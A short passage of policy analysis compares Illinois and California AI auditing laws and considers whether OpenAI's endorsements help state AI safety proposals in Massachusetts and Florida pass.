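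Alarm over the summer's incidents can't explain why one state's law is stricter, however. Illinois required developers to hire auditors before the incidents, while California's auditing laws came afterward and still don't require any developer to hire one. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the laws in both states, so their endorsement can't explain the difference either. Local negotiations and the governors' preferences probably decided how strict each law would be.

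Two other states could provide better tests. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI supported independent audits in a safety bill that Massachusetts was still considering, so this time the company had backed a demanding rule before the outcome was known. In Florida that month, the attorney general proposed criminal penalties for AI companies and a power to suspend their operations. OpenAI had said nothing about the proposal, according to The Next Web. If Massachusetts enacts its audit requirement and Florida's plan fails, that would slightly strengthen the case that endorsement helps proposals pass, but the two proposals differ so much that other factors might explain the result.
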